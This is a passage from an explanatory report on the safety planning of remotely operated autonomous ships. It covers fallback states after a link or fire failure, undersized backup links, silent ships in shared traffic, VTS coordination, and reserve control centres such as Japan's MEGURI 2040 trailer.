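Four of the five ships are in a fallback state by 02:03, assuming the *Hazel*'s fallback state is to remain at anchor. The *Fir* is in the most trouble. A fire in a compartment linked to control should leave a ship either under control or in a fallback state (III/20.2.2), but the *Fir* cannot hold position without its engine. If it drifts at 1.5 knots, it will reach the shoal in two hours. Its anchor should work remotely or automatically in an emergency (III/23.2.5), so it could still try to anchor if the tug is late. The emergency towing gear should also deploy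 without a crew where there is no other way to deploy it quickly (III/23.2.4).

Having nobody on board makes it easier to release the gas, because Hansen only has to be sure that no technician is aboard.

#### Why the spare link is too small

Connectivity should stay at full capacity after a single failure (III/17.2.5), so in principle the cut cable should make no difference. But each certificate covers only one ship. The spare link could have enough capacity for the *Birch* or the *Elm* alone and still fail when five ships switch to it at once.

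Each ship's concept of operations also ranks its data for times when capacity is short (III/17.2.7). The *Birch* may put its radar first and the *Fir* its fire camera, but neither ranking determines which of the two has priority on the network. In the example, Dahl can make that choice only because the centre has a fleet-wide rule and the equipment to apply it.

#### If the fire is at the centre

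Suppose instead that the centre catches fire at 02:02 and everyone has to leave. The second centre must take the *Fir* first, without a briefing from Hansen. Even if its operators need only ten minutes to get ready, nobody ashore can release the gas until 02:12. III/20.2.7 provides for controlling the extinguishing systems remotely and on board, but it does not expressly call for a ship to put out a fire by itself, so flag States should ask what an unmanned ship would do during those ten minutes.

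When the centre is evacuated, the five masters also remain responsible for their ships but have no means to intervene. The second centre therefore needs replacement masters who already know the ships, as well as operators, and the backup plan should list both.

### Stopping can be the wrong thing to do

The *Alder* kept moving because stopping in the channel could have caused a collision. The collision regulations require ships to avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if they can. A fallback state should also avoid harm to other ships (II/8.4.3). The framework for the concept of operations allows different fallback states for different parts of a voyage, so a company can plan for "continue slowly to the waiting area" in a channel and "stop" in open water.

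Specialists in automated driving disagree about the same issue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop, and argues that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane may not qualify as "level 4". The same suspicion should apply to a ship that stops in a channel because it has lost its operator.

A moving fallback also has a weakness, because the ship must deal with traffic while nobody can correct its mistakes. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) describes an imagined case in which a port's AI loses contact with its human supervisors as several container ships approach. It proposes a gradual shift from human to automatic control, and suggests research on how an AI could signal that it is working with incomplete information. The *Alder* might slow down as its information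 about the traffic gets worse, and stop only as a last resort. The proposal has not been trialled.

Ships can also get in each other's way. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggested that this is hard to resolve when the software treats each vehicle as independent. If the approval papers for the *Alder* and the *Elm* name the same waiting area, and it has room for only one ship, the plans fail when both ships need it at once. A centre could check once an hour where every ship would end up if all of them lost contact at that moment. If two would end up in the same place, the centre could slow one down while it still has a link.

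### A silent ship in other people's traffic

Remote operators normally talk to nearby vessels through the ship's own radio. When the data link fails, they can no longer use that radio, and nearby vessels hear nothing from the ship unless it can transmit a message by itself. A fishing skipper who calls the *Alder* to ask what it will do next gets no answer and cannot tell whether anyone heard the call.

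Under the collision regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre because of exceptional circumstances is "not under command" and shows two red lights, one above the other. Other powered vessels must then keep out of its way. The drifting *Fir* clearly qualifies. The *Elm* is harder to classify because it can still move, and the lights could mislead people if it suddenly dodged. Each fallback state should therefore have specified lights and a recorded radio message, such as "holding position, no remote control".

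Many busy waters have a vessel traffic service (VTS), a shore station that monitors shipping by radar and radio and can issue warnings and instructions. IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation, issues guidance for these stations. Its draft guideline *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024) recommends that a VTS know who is in command of each ship, how to reach that person, and whether more than one remote centre may control the ship. The station should also be able to display information from a centre that has lost contact with its ship.

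That last recommendation is useful, but the centre's knowledge of the ship's position will be out of date within minutes, while the VTS still has radar. The centre can add the ship's plan, which is for the *Alder* to continue at six knots and stop in the waiting area at 02:23. The VTS can then warn other traffic and keep the area clear. Companies should send these plans to the VTS before the voyage, because after a fire there may be nobody at the centre to provide them.

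The draft has only one sentence on emergencies involving autonomous ships, which advises stations to make their internal procedures reflect the mix of ships. It has no procedure for when several ships from one centre stop communicating at the same time. A VTS might then be trying to reach the same two operators about five ships, much as San Francisco's staff waited on Waymo's hotline. The centre needs a separate phone number for the VTS, answered by someone who is not operating a ship.

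IALA also points out that everyone on a shared radio channel hears both sides of a conversation. As ships and shore stations move to digital messages, bystanders could lose that information. In an emergency, the VTS should repeat the important parts by voice over the radio, since the fishing skipper near the *Alder* may have only a radio.

### Who is in reserve, and where?

In the fire scenario, the second centre needed eight minutes to get two people to their desks and another ten for them to take over the first ships. Even those times were optimistic, because operators at another centre may not have looked at the *Elm* for a month.

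A centre can shorten the delay by giving the reserve team a constant feed of live data and regular watches with the same ships, but this costs nearly as much as running a second control room full time. A backup room left unstaffed until needed is cheaper and can still help a ship that is safely at anchor, but it is too slow for one in traffic.

The second centre also needs its own five certificates and five manning documents in advance. The concept of operations should describe the number and location of the centres, the redundancy they provide and the conditions for moving control between them (Annex 2, sections 6.2 and 6.3). Even so, all five ships' papers could list the same second centre as the backup, even if it had only two control stations and could not steer all five ships at once.

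Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme has gone further than most by putting its second centre in a trailer. The permanent centre is at Furuno Electric's premises, while Japan Radio Co. developed the mobile one, according to NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026). Using different developers lowers the chance that one fault disables both centres, but a fault in something they share, such as a satellite network or the software on the ships, could still do so.

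On 10 December 2025, the trailer stood at Shin-Okayama Port and supported the ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* during a demonstration of unmanned navigation, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*. Because it has to be towed to a safe place, the trailer is better suited to the days after an earthquake than to the first ten minutes of a power cut. To help in those minutes, it would already have to be parked, connected and staffed.

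Companies can guard against shared software faults more cheaply. They can update one ship and wait before updating the others, and they can update the two centres on different days. A fallback response should be testable (II/8.4.2), and companies should also test failures on the whole fleet at once. Disconnecting all five ships together in quiet water would expose an undersized spare link or a crowded waiting area that five separate tests would miss.

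Paper exercises can find some problems earlier. Park, Johnsen and colleagues were the first to apply an established method, Crisis Intervention and Operability Analysis, to a remote centre for autonomous ships. After the autonomous ferry *Estelle* launched in Stockholm in 2023, they were preparing for a centre that would let fewer people supervise several vessels.

The most dependable reserve may be people on the ship. Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the MEGURI consortium, told NYK that the consortium's system leaves the bridge unmanned but keeps people on board, who can step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable. They can reach the controls without a data link and would still be there if the centre caught fire. They also account for much of the cost owners hoped to save, so a company that wants no one on board should first show that its ships can get through the same hour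 alone.
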